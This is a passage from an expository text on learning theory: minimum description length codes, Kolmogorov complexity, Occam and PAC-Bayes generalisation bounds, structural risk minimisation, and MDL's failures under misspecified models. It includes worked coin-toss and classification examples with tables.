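Each prediction uses only earlier outcomes, so a hypothesis that only memorises them gains nothing. Grünwald and Roos compare this to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. Unlike cross-validation, a prequential code predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones.

The table gives the total number of bits under each code.

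| Code | 7 heads in 10 | 8 heads in 10 | 70 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Biased coin, two-part (number of heads stated exactly) | 12.3 | 10.7 | 94.8 |
| Biased coin, equal-weight mixture or Laplace's rule | 10.4 | 9.0 | 91.3 |
| Biased coin, NML | 11.0 | 9.4 | 91.9 |

Seventy heads in 100 tosses is the same proportion as seven in ten, but MDL now selects the biased coin. Under NML, the data take 88.1 bits and the model takes 3.7. The better fit saves about 0.12 bits per toss, so the total saving grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the number of bits for the model grows only logarithmically. NML still selects the fair coin at 14 heads in 20 tosses and switches to the biased coin by 21 in 30.

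With eight heads in ten tosses, the crude two-part code selects the fair coin and the other codes select the biased one. The mixture code is shorter than NML in all three columns because NML is designed for the worst case. For ten heads in a row, NML is shorter, at 2.2 bits compared with 3.5 for the mixture.

### Why a parameter costs about half a log m bits

The two-part code for 100 tosses wastes bits by stating the number of heads exactly. A coin that gave 70 heads could easily have given 66 or 74, so the last digit of θ is mostly noise. The best precision minimises the sum of the bits used to state θ and the extra bits needed to encode the tosses when θ is rounded.

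Near the best fit θ̂, describing the data with a slightly different θ adds approximately

m × I × (θ − θ̂)² / (2 ln 2) bits,

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves. For a coin it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), or about 4.8 at θ = 0.7. If we allow only values of θ spaced s apart, naming one takes about log₂(1/s) bits, and rounding moves θ by at most s/2. The extra cost is then at most

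log₂(1/s) + m × I × s² / (8 ln 2).

The total is smallest when s = 2/√(mI). The second term is then a constant of about 0.7 bits, and the first is ½ log₂ m plus a constant. Quadrupling the sample therefore halves the best spacing and adds one bit to the first term.

For 100 tosses, the best spacing between allowed values is about 0.09. Suppose we allow the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Naming one takes 3.3 bits, and using 0.65 instead of 0.70 makes the encoded data 0.8 bits longer. The total falls from 94.8 to 92.3 bits, which is close to the code length under normalised maximum likelihood (NML).

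With k parameters, the same argument gives a total description length of about

−log₂ P(D|ĥ) + (k/2) log₂ m.

Rissanen derived this in 1978. In the same year Schwarz reached it by approximating a Bayesian mixture, and statisticians know it as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It leaves out terms that do not grow with m, which can matter when data are few. For regular models, NML has the more precise cost

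log₂ S ≈ (k/2) log₂(m/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ,

where det I(θ) is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. For the coin this is ½ log₂ m + 0.33, which gives 2.0 bits for 10 tosses and 3.6 for 100, against exact values of 2.2 and 3.7.

The integral can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two formulas that relate the strength of a stimulus, such as light, to its perceived strength. Stevens' formula is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), both with added noise. The researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula, yet Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of them. A penalty based only on the number of parameters cannot correct for this because both formulas have two, but NML penalises Stevens' formula more.

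### Why the formula does not carry over to neural networks

The derivation requires a regular model, in which different parameter settings always give different distributions and the fit worsens in every direction away from the best setting. It also requires far more examples than parameters. Neural networks are often trained on fewer examples than this, and they are not regular. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the network's output.

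Applying the formula anyway gives absurd results. With 50,000 images, ½ log₂ m is 7.8 bits per weight, so describing a network with a million weights would take 7.8 million bits. If there are ten classes, listing all the labels without any model takes only about 166,000 bits.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of parameters with a measure of volume. Its two-part code gives a distribution a short description if many parameter settings produce nearly the same one. The description's length is the logarithm of a ratio, the total volume of parameter space divided by the volume of settings within a tolerance ε, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/m. In a regular model with k parameters, the settings within the tolerance extend about √ε in each direction, so their volume is proportional to ε^(k/2) and the description length again grows as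 (k/2) log₂ m.

In a singular (non-regular) model, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ for some other exponent λ, called the learning coefficient. For example, if we write a coin's bias as the sum of two adjustable numbers, the acceptable settings form a strip that is narrow in only one direction, so λ is 1/2, although k/2 is 1. Urdshals and colleagues prove that their code adds λ log m to the description length, to leading order. The proof assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, and the true λ of a large language model is unknown.

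Computing NML directly is not practical either, because it requires finding the best-fitting network for every possible dataset, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out. The prequential code avoids this. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for a network. The sender and receiver share the inputs, architecture, initial weights and training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the network on all the labels so far, then use it to encode and decode the next block. The receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent its weights. Researchers use the regret, measured against the final network, as the model's description length, and they can compute it for real networks.

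### Kolmogorov complexity

All these codes describe data using a chosen class of hypotheses. The most general version of this idea allows any computer program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of the data, K(D), is the length of the shortest program that prints D and then stops. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed the concept independently in the 1960s, and Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on it.

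Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records fair coin tosses, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third is random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose D has a short program in language B. In language A, we can write an interpreter for B and attach that program to it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

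K_A(D) ≤ K_B(D) + c.

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on the data. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so the two complexities differ by at most a fixed amount, a result called the invariance theorem.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing when there is little data. If c is 1,000 bits, changing the language cannot make the repeating string look random, because the difference in description length is nearly 10,000 bits. But after 100 tosses, the description using the biased coin was only 8 bits shorter, and a change of language could reverse that. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, find the same limitation in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They prove that, as the Transformers' computing resources grow, suitable two-part codes come within a constant of the shortest two-part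 description of any dataset. They caution that this constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex.

There is also no program that computes K(D) for every D. Suppose one existed and was a million bits long. We could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity is at least two million bits. This is a contradiction, because the program would be far shorter than two million bits, and no program that short can print such a string. Trying every program from the shortest upwards does not help, because some run forever and no general test can identify them all.

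The length of any program that prints D is still an upper limit on K(D). Practical MDL uses restricted codes, such as those for the coin, for which we can calculate or approximate the shortest description. These codes miss some regularities. For example, a short program prints the first 10,000 binary digits of π, but the biased-coin code cannot compress them.

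## Why should a model with a short description predict new data well?

A short hypothesis that fits a large sample will probably predict well, because there are few short hypotheses and a bad one is unlikely to fit by accident. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) turned this idea into a theorem in *Occam's razor*, named after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well.

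### Few short hypotheses, few lucky fits

We assume noiseless labels and a learner that always finds a hypothesis with no training errors. We fix a prefix-free code for hypotheses and allow only codewords of at most ℓ bits. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^ℓ hypotheses have codewords this short.

A hypothesis with a true risk above 5% fits all 1,000 independent examples with probability below 0.95^1000, or about 5 in 10^23. There are about a million hypotheses of up to 20 bits, so the probability that any of them with a true risk above 5% fits all the examples is below one in 10^16. For hypotheses of up to 100 bits, the same calculation gives an upper bound far above 1, which doesn't limit the probability at all.

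In general, the finite-class bound for perfect fits guarantees a true risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

m ≥ (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The description length therefore controls how many examples the learner needs, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, point out.

How short a description must be depends on the sample size. In Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, the hypothesis may grow with the number of examples, m, but no faster than m^β for some β below 1. A look-up table grows too fast, because it takes n + 1 bits for every example when inputs are n bits long. As β approaches 1, the number of examples the chapter's theorem requires grows without limit.

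The theorem does not require the shortest hypothesis that fits the data, which can be very hard to compute. For example, a spam filter might check 1,000 yes-or-no features of each email. The true rule marks an email as spam exactly when three conditions hold, each requiring a particular feature to be present or absent. Stating the number of conditions in a rule takes 10 bits, and identifying each condition takes 11 bits.

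Kearns and Vazirani describe a greedy method for such problems. It lists every condition that all the spam in the sample satisfies, then repeatedly picks the one that excludes the most remaining legitimate emails. The three true conditions together exclude all legitimate emails, so at each step some condition excludes at least a third of those that remain. With 1,472 examples, 18 steps are enough.

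| Rule the learner outputs | Description length | Examples for a true risk of at most 10%, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any list of conditions that fits | 1,585 bits | 11,017 |
| The greedy method's list, up to 18 conditions | 208 bits | 1,472 |
| A list of at most three conditions that fits | 43 bits | 329 |

### A separate guarantee for each length

A learner that fixes ℓ in advance gets the same guarantee for a 5-bit rule as for a 100-bit one. We can get a tighter guarantee for shorter rules by dividing the allowed failure probability δ unequally. We assign each hypothesis h, whose codeword has |h| bits, a share equal to δ × 2^−|h|. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ.

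For a single hypothesis, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap above ε to e^(−2mε²). We set this equal to the hypothesis's share and solve for ε:

e^(−2mε²) = δ × 2^−|h|, so ε = √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

By the union bound, the probability that any hypothesis exceeds its own limit is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

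L(h) − L_S(h) ≤ √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

This is the Occam bound. It holds for all hypotheses at once, and so also for the one that the learner picks after seeing the data. If we divide δ in the same way for perfect fits, every hypothesis with no training errors satisfies

L(h) ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a 100-bit rule at 95% confidence, |h| ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, which sum to 72.3. With 1,000 examples, the true risk is at most 72.3/1,000, or about 7.2%, if the rule fits the examples perfectly. Otherwise, the true risk exceeds the error rate on the examples by at most √(72.3/2,000), or about 19 percentage points.

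| Description length | Largest true risk after a perfect fit to 1,000 examples | Largest gap otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.7% | 9.2 points |
| 100 bits | 7.2% | 19.0 points |
| 1,000 bits | 69.6% | 59.0 points |

Rules that make only a few training errors fall between these two cases. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) proves a version of the bound that is tighter when the error rate is low, because an error rate near zero fluctuates less from sample to sample than one near 50%. If a 100-bit rule gets 2% of 10,000 examples wrong, the Occam bound above limits its true risk to 8.0%, and McAllester's version limits it to 4.6%.

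### The number of parameters does not appear

Neither formula contains the number of parameters. A model with many parameters still gets a strong guarantee if a short codeword identifies the hypothesis the learner chose.

McAllester illustrates this with sparse models, in which most parameters are zero. The earlier network, with one million 16-bit weights and 50,000 training images, had a vacuous finite-class bound. A different code records the number of nonzero weights and each one's position and value. If only 100 weights are nonzero, this takes about 3,600 bits, and the largest gap is 16 percentage points. The code also covers all other settings of the network, but gives most of them long codewords and weak guarantees.

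The bound holds even if the prior is poorly chosen, though it will be looser. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, emphasises that the prior need not contain the true hypothesis and that the training procedure need not use it. One can train a model by any method, then compress it with a code fixed beforehand and put the file size into the formula. If all |H| hypotheses in a finite class have equal weight, |h| ln 2 becomes ln|H|, and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound.

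Wilson argues that it is better to keep an unrestricted class of hypotheses and prefer some of them, which he calls a soft inductive bias, than to restrict the class. In one experiment, he fits polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. These penalised polynomials match or outperform both quadratics and unpenalised polynomials of degree 15 across training sets of various sizes and three target functions of differing complexity.

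### Turning the bound into a learning rule

Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, selects the hypothesis with the lowest guaranteed true risk. With description lengths as the measure of complexity, it minimises

L_S(h) + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

For example, suppose a 20-bit rule gets 12% of the training examples wrong and a 200-bit rule gets 3% wrong. With 1,000 examples, the sums are 21.2% and 29.6%, so SRM selects the short rule. If the error rates stay the same with 10,000 examples, the sums are 14.9% and 11.4%, and SRM selects the long rule.

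SRM also works when single hypotheses have no finite description. The user arranges the hypotheses into a sequence of classes, each with a finite VC dimension, and gives the n-th class a weight w(n) so that the weights add up to at most 1. Polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on are one such sequence. If d_n is the VC dimension of the n-th class, the penalty is proportional to

√( (d_n + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

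The class of polynomials of all degrees has infinite VC dimension, so ERM has no guarantee on it, but SRM does. With high probability, the hypothesis SRM chooses has a true risk no higher than that of any hypothesis in the sequence plus twice that hypothesis's penalty. Sterkenburg proves that ERM has no guarantee of this kind on any class with infinite VC dimension.

The penalty in this guarantee depends on the best hypothesis. The user does not know which hypothesis that is, so they cannot use the guarantee to calculate in advance how many examples are enough. After training, they can still compute an upper bound on the true risk of the selected hypothesis.

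SRM and the two-part code both balance fit against description length, but they minimise different sums. The two-part code adds the bits for the hypothesis to the bits for the data, whereas SRM adds the square root of the description length to an error rate. If some hypotheses fit perfectly and the learner considers only those, both methods select the shortest. With noisy labels they can select different hypotheses, and the Occam bound does not show that the one selected by the two-part code is a good choice.

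### From single hypotheses to distributions

The Occam bound gives no guarantee for a hypothesis with infinitely precise parameters, because the hypothesis's codeword would be infinitely long. PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester developed in the late 1990s, avoid this problem by applying to many similar hypotheses together. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning.

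The learner starts with a prior P, fixed before the data arrive, and outputs a distribution Q over hypotheses, which may depend on the data. To make a prediction, it draws a hypothesis at random from Q. For losses between 0 and 1 and any number λ > 1/2 fixed in advance, McAllester states the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ [1 / (1 − 1/(2λ))] × [ L_S(Q) + (λ/m) × (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) ].

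The terms have these meanings:

- L(Q) is the average true risk of a hypothesis drawn from Q.
- L_S(Q) is the average empirical risk of a hypothesis drawn from Q.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h comes from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses to which P gave little weight.
- λ sets the balance between fit and divergence. McAllester notes that values above 10 bring almost no benefit.

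The formula becomes an Occam bound if Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, because KL(Q‖P) is then ln(1/P(h)), which is |h| ln 2 for a code-based prior.

Thresholds on a line show the advantage of spreading the weight. Let P be uniform over thresholds between 0 and 1, and suppose every threshold between 0.40 and 0.41 fits 200 examples perfectly. If Q puts all its weight on one threshold, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because a single threshold has zero prior probability. If Q is instead uniform over the interval from 0.40 to 0.41, which has 1% of the prior probability, KL(Q‖P) is ln 100, or 4.6. With λ = 1, the average true risk is then at most 2 × (4.6 + 3.0)/200, or 7.6%.

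The proof replaces the union bound with an average. A version of it appears in van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*. For each hypothesis, define

f(h) = (m/λ) × [ (1 − 1/(2λ)) L(h) − L_S(h) ],

which is large when the empirical risk is misleadingly low.

1. For a fixed h, the expected value of e^f(h) over random samples is at most 1, because the examples are independent.
2. This remains true if we also average over hypotheses drawn from P, because P does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over P exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
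3. For any Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), and rearranging gives the bound.

The distribution that minimises the bound gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to P(h) × e^(−m L_S(h)/λ). With λ = 1, each training mistake multiplies a hypothesis's weight by about 0.37. This resembles Bayesian updating, but the guarantee does not require the true hypothesis to have been drawn from P.

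For linear classifiers, McAllester takes P to be a normal distribution centred on zero and Q to be the same distribution centred on the learned weights. The divergence is then half the squared length of the weight vector. A vector of length 10 gives a divergence of 50, however many weights it has.

The bound limits the average true risk L(Q) of hypotheses drawn from Q, not the risk of each one. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, notes that one can also combine the hypotheses in a vote weighted by Q. With two labels, the vote is wrong only where hypotheses with at least half the total weight are wrong, so its true risk is at most 2L(Q).

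### The best trade-off for estimating a distribution

In minimum description length, the loss is often the number of bits needed to encode an outcome. This number has no upper limit, so the bounds above do not apply directly. In *Minimum complexity density estimation*, Barron and Cover (1991) analysed two-part codes in this setting, where the aim is to estimate the distribution p that generated the data.

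Each candidate distribution q has a description of L(q) bits. The relative entropy D(p‖q) is the expected number of extra bits per example when the code is based on q instead of p. Barron and Cover define the index of resolvability as

R_m(p) = the smallest value, over all q, of L(q)/m + D(p‖q).

The index limits how many bits the two-part code wastes. For any q, the code's total length is at most L(q) bits to name q plus the bits needed to encode the data with q. On average, the code therefore uses at most L(q) + m × D(p‖q) more bits than the best code for someone who knows p. This also holds for the q that minimises the bound, so the average waste per example is at most R_m(p).

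Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.72. A code uses 1 bit to describe a fair coin, 6 bits for each other probability with one decimal place, and 9 bits for each probability with two decimal places.

| Tosses | Fair coin | 0.7 | 0.72 | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.601 | 0.900 | Fair coin |
| 100 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.145 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.72 |

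Each entry is L(q)/m + D(p‖q), in bits per toss. With 100 tosses, 0.7 is a better choice than the exact true probability because the second decimal place takes more bits to describe than it saves.

Barron and Cover proved that the index also bounds how fast the estimated distribution approaches p, if the code satisfies a condition slightly stronger than Kraft's inequality. The estimator therefore does well whenever some simple distribution is close to p, even if p has no short description. It converges nearly as fast as a method restricted in advance to the subclass of distributions that contains p. In 1994 Barron applied the index to neural networks, where it combines the approximation error, the complexity of the network and the sample size.

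### From learning back to compression

Conversely, a learner that predicts well can be used to compress data. Suppose a sender and receiver both have the same 10,000 inputs, and the sender wants to transmit their labels, which take 10,000 bits without compression. If a learner finds a 2,000-bit hypothesis that is wrong on 100 of the inputs, the sender can transmit the hypothesis and a list of the exceptions. Naming 100 positions out of 10,000 takes about 800 bits, so the total is about 2,800 bits.

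In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse of the theorem by Blumer and colleagues. They proved that if a class is learnable in Valiant's sense, and adding a list of exceptions to any member gives another member, then some algorithm finds short hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly. In their proof, the length of the hypothesis depended on the confidence level. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, showed that the converse holds without this dependence.

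Another form of compression keeps a few training examples instead of a short formula. For a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples are enough, because the smallest rectangle around them labels the entire sample correctly. Choosing 4 examples out of 500 takes only about 31 bits, even if the coordinates have unlimited precision. The other 496 examples then serve as a test, and a union bound over the possible choices limits the true risk to about 5% at 95% confidence.

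According to Goldberg and colleagues, a two-label class can be compressed in this way if and only if it is learnable. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d, but their upper bound on that size grows exponentially with d. It is still not known whether a size proportional to d is always enough.

Arithmetic coding turns a probabilistic predictor into a code. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the next symbol. It keeps the part for the actual symbol, then repeats. For example, Laplace's rule gives the successive outcomes in the coin sequence heads, heads, tails probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. The interval shrinks to 0–1/2, then 0–1/3, and finally 1/4–1/3. The codeword 0100 covers 1/4 to 5/16, which lies inside the final interval,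 so it identifies the sequence. In general, a sequence with predicted probability P takes at most about log₂(1/P) + 2 bits.

Conversely, any prefix-free code defines a distribution if we scale the weights given by its code lengths to sum to 1. Goldberg and colleagues show that the relative entropy between the true distribution and this one is at most the code's expected excess length. So if a code wastes 0.01 bits per message on average, its distribution is within 0.01 bits of the true one.

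These conversions ignore computing time. Arithmetic coding needs the probability of each next symbol, but some learners produce only a program that generates random examples. Goldberg and colleagues report that, under a plausible assumption in complexity theory, some sources are easy to generate but no efficient encoder can compress them close to the theoretical minimum.

### The conditions for the guarantee

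The Occam bound requires the same three conditions as the finite-class bound, and a useful result requires a fourth.

- The user fixes the code or prior before seeing the data. It is legitimate to design the code on one dataset and apply the bound to a separate one.
- The examples, including new ones, are independent draws from a single source.
- The loss has an upper limit. McAllester suggests capping an unbounded loss such as squared error at a fixed value, which also makes learning less sensitive to outliers. The guarantee then applies to the capped loss.
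- Some hypothesis with a short description fits the data well. The bound is still true without this condition, but it does not guarantee good predictions. If 1,000 labels come from fair coin tosses, the probability that any rule of up to 100 bits fits them all is at most 2^−900.

The proof relies on there being few hypotheses with short codewords, and it uses no other property of those hypotheses. As Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the same reasoning works for any small set of programs, including a set of very long ones.

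## What happens when the data are noisy or no model is right?

With noisy labels, minimum description length (MDL) can keep selecting bad hypotheses no matter how much data there is, because its penalty for long hypotheses is too small. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) avoids this by using a penalty that grows with the sample size.

### How heavily to penalise a long hypothesis

If a hypothesis h gets k of the m labels wrong, the two-part code uses |h| bits to state h and log₂ C(m, k) bits to identify which k labels to change. The second number is close to m × entropy(k/m), where

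entropy(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

MDL therefore minimises approximately

|h| + m × entropy(L_S(h)),

and a bit of hypothesis counts exactly as much as a bit of data. SRM minimises the Occam bound. If we multiply that bound by m and leave out constants, it becomes

√m × √|h| + m × L_S(h).

For a given hypothesis, the SRM penalty grows with the square root of the sample size, while the MDL penalty stays the same.

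Suppose that, with 10,000 training examples, a 20-bit rule gets 10% of the labels wrong and a 4,000-bit rule gets them all right.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for its mistakes | Total | Occam bound on true risk (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 4,684 | 4,704 | 12.9% |
| Long | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 37.3% |

MDL selects the long rule and SRM selects the short one. The long rule's perfect fit is weak evidence that its true risk is low. A rule with a true risk of 24% fits all 10,000 examples by chance with probability 0.76^10,000, or about 2^−3,959, but there can be up to 2^4,000 rules of this length, so some of them may well fit by chance.

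### A problem that MDL never solves

In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) constructed a classification problem and proved that the true risk of the hypothesis MDL selects never approaches the lowest risk in the class.

Each input is an infinite string of bits, and hypothesis j predicts that the label equals bit j. We can set the problem's two error rates to 20% and 35%.

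- A fair coin decides the label.
- Hypothesis h₀ is wrong on a random 20% of examples.
- A random 70% of examples are "hard". On these, each of the other hypotheses h₁, h₂, … guesses independently. On the remaining "easy" examples they are all correct, so each has a true risk of 35%.

With 100,000 training examples, about 70,000 are hard. The probability that a particular bad hypothesis labels them all correctly is about 2^−70,000, but there are infinitely many bad hypotheses, and one of the first 2^70,000 or so probably does. In a code that numbers the hypotheses efficiently, that hypothesis's codeword takes little more than 70,000 bits. Because it makes no mistakes on the sample, the description needs nothing more. Listing h₀'s mistakes takes about 72,200 bits, so MDL selects the bad hypothesis.

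More data do not help, because both totals grow in proportion to the sample size. The selected hypothesis keeps changing, but its true risk is always 35%. A shorter codeword for h₀ doesn't help either, since it saves only a fixed number of bits. SRM avoids the mistake because the Occam bound for the lucky hypothesis stays at about 49% as the sample grows, while the bound for h₀ approaches 20%.

The construction works whenever the true risk of the bad hypotheses is below entropy(L*)/2, where L* is the true risk of the best hypothesis. The gap between the two risks is largest at L* = 20%, where MDL can end up with a risk of 36%. The result requires a code whose codewords lengthen slowly down the list, but such codes are recommended in MDL theory when the hypotheses have no natural grouping. If the codewords lengthen d times as fast, the limit falls to entropy(L*)/(2d), which still exceeds L*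 when L* is small enough.

A Bayesian who predicts by a vote over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the data, can fail too. Grünwald and Langford prove that the Bayesian's error can stay close to 26% when L* = 20%. Their 2004 paper of the same title gave 36% for this case as well, but its theorem contained an error. They still suspect that 36% is correct.

### What misspecification means

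To compute a code length, MDL has to turn each hypothesis into a probability distribution. The standard conversion assumes that labels differ from h(x) with the same probability for every input. A model is misspecified if none of its distributions generated the data.

The model in Grünwald and Langford's problem is misspecified because the bits that h₀ ignores also carry information about the label. Whenever h₁, h₂ and the rest all agree, the example is easy and they are right. The best possible predictor would follow them on easy examples and h₀ on hard ones, but this predictor is not in the class. The same failure also occurs under milder misspecification, in a variant where h₀ is the best possible predictor but makes all its mistakes on hard examples, so the noise varies with the input.

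Several conditions rule out the failure, though each has a cost:

- **A class with finite VC dimension.** This gives up the freedom to use a class of any size, which was MDL's main attraction.
- **A richer noise model.** Some decision-tree methods estimate a separate error rate for each leaf of the tree. They can represent almost any pattern of noise, but may need far more data.
- **A model that includes all averages of its distributions.** Earlier theory suggests that MDL then converges to the distribution closest to the truth in log loss, the number of bits needed to encode each outcome. That distribution may classify badly. Grünwald and Langford give an example with three hypotheses that are each wrong a third of the time, while the closest average is wrong half the time.

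They agree with critics that nobody is likely to meet their exact problem in practice, but argue that related failures could occur in more realistic settings.

### Why probability forecasts can still be good

The Bayesian mixture has a loss guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data, even if every hypothesis is wrong. If we use the mixture to forecast each label from the earlier ones, its total log loss is the length of the mixture code, which is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights. Over many labels, its average loss is therefore at most about entropy(L*) bits per label.

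This gives only a weak limit on classification errors. When the mixture picks the wrong label, it has given the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit. Its long-run error rate is therefore at most entropy(L*), but for L* = 10% this bound is 47%, barely better than guessing.

The guarantee also does not cover the single hypothesis that two-part MDL selects. In the construction above, that hypothesis makes no training errors, so its estimated noise level is zero. If we forecast with this estimate, encoding the first mistake on new data takes infinitely many bits.

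Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar conflict in polynomial regression. In their simplest example, a coin toss decides how each data point is generated. After heads, x is random between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around 0. After tails, both are exactly 0. The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which is among the candidates, but the model wrongly assumes the same amount of noise at every x.

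With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, Bayesian averaging overfitted and predicted badly. It worked well when the researchers removed the points at (0, 0), even though these points lie on the correct line. The mixture can have a low log loss while predicting y poorly, because an average of many distributions may differ from all of them. Grünwald and van Ommen call it "hypercompression" when the mixture has a much lower log loss than the best single distribution in the model.

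### A lower learning rate

Grünwald's remedy is to make the data count for less. Each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to

P(h) × P(D|h)^η,

where η is the learning rate. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. In a two-part code, the same change multiplies the bits for the data by η, which is equivalent to multiplying the bits for the hypothesis by 1/η.

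The best η depends on the unknown source, and the usual Bayesian way of estimating it tends to give a value near 1. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm tries several values. For each one, it goes through the data in order and calculates the expected loss from predicting the next outcome with a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the current weights. It then selects the η with the lowest total loss. A mixture can forecast well even if its members are individually poor, but the expected loss of a randomly drawn member is then high. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well.

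A rate η below 1 is useful even for correct models, because Barron and Cover's convergence theorem for two-part codes holds for any η below 1 but needs extra assumptions at η = 1. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that it is unclear how often real data cause such failures. In their experiments, the effect was also smaller when the points at (0, 0) had a little noise.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

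Overfitting may do no lasting harm, some harm, or enough to make predictions useless. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort learning methods by what happens to their expected true risk as the sample grows without limit.

| Kind | Limit in classification | Limit for squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest risk that any predictor can achieve | The lowest risk that any predictor can achieve | A smooth curve with ever narrower spikes to reach the noisy points |
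| Tempered | Above the lowest risk, but better than random guessing | Above the lowest risk, but finite | Straight lines joining neighbouring points |
| Catastrophic | No better than random guessing | Infinite | A polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point |

The same terms apply to methods that do not interpolate. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, neural networks were tempered when trained until they fitted noisy labels perfectly, and benign when training stopped early.

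### The worst case for every penalty

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out how badly MDL can overfit for different penalties. Their rule minimises

λ|h| + log₂ C(m, k)

among hypotheses with a training error of at most 50%. Standard MDL has λ = 1, and a learning rate of η corresponds to λ = 1/η. For each λ, they determined the highest limiting true risk that any code and any data source can produce when the best hypothesis has a true risk of L*.

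For λ = 1, their construction is simpler than Grünwald and Langford's. Each bad hypothesis is wrong on every example independently with probability q. It fits m examples perfectly with probability (1 − q)^m, so a lucky one should appear among the first (1 − q)^−m or so, with a codeword of about −m log₂(1 − q) bits. MDL prefers it to the best hypothesis if this is less than m × entropy(L*), which means that

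q < 1 − 2^(−entropy(L*)).

When L* = 10%, the entropy is 0.469 bits and the limit on the error is 1 − 2^(−0.469), or about 28%. Zhu and Srebro proved that the error cannot exceed this limit. Grünwald and Langford's construction reaches only 23% at this noise level, and they gave no upper limit for MDL. For λ below 1, the exponent in the limit becomes −entropy(L*)/λ. A more complicated formula covers fixed values of λ above 1.

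| λ | Highest limiting true risk when L* = 10% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 100% | Catastrophic overfitting |
| 0.47 | 50% | No better than guessing |
| 1 (standard MDL) | 28% | Tempered |
| 2 | 17% | Tempered |
| 10 | 11% | Tempered |
| Growing without limit, but more slowly than m/log m | 10% | Reaches the best hypothesis |
| More than 10 times m | 50% | Catastrophic underfitting |

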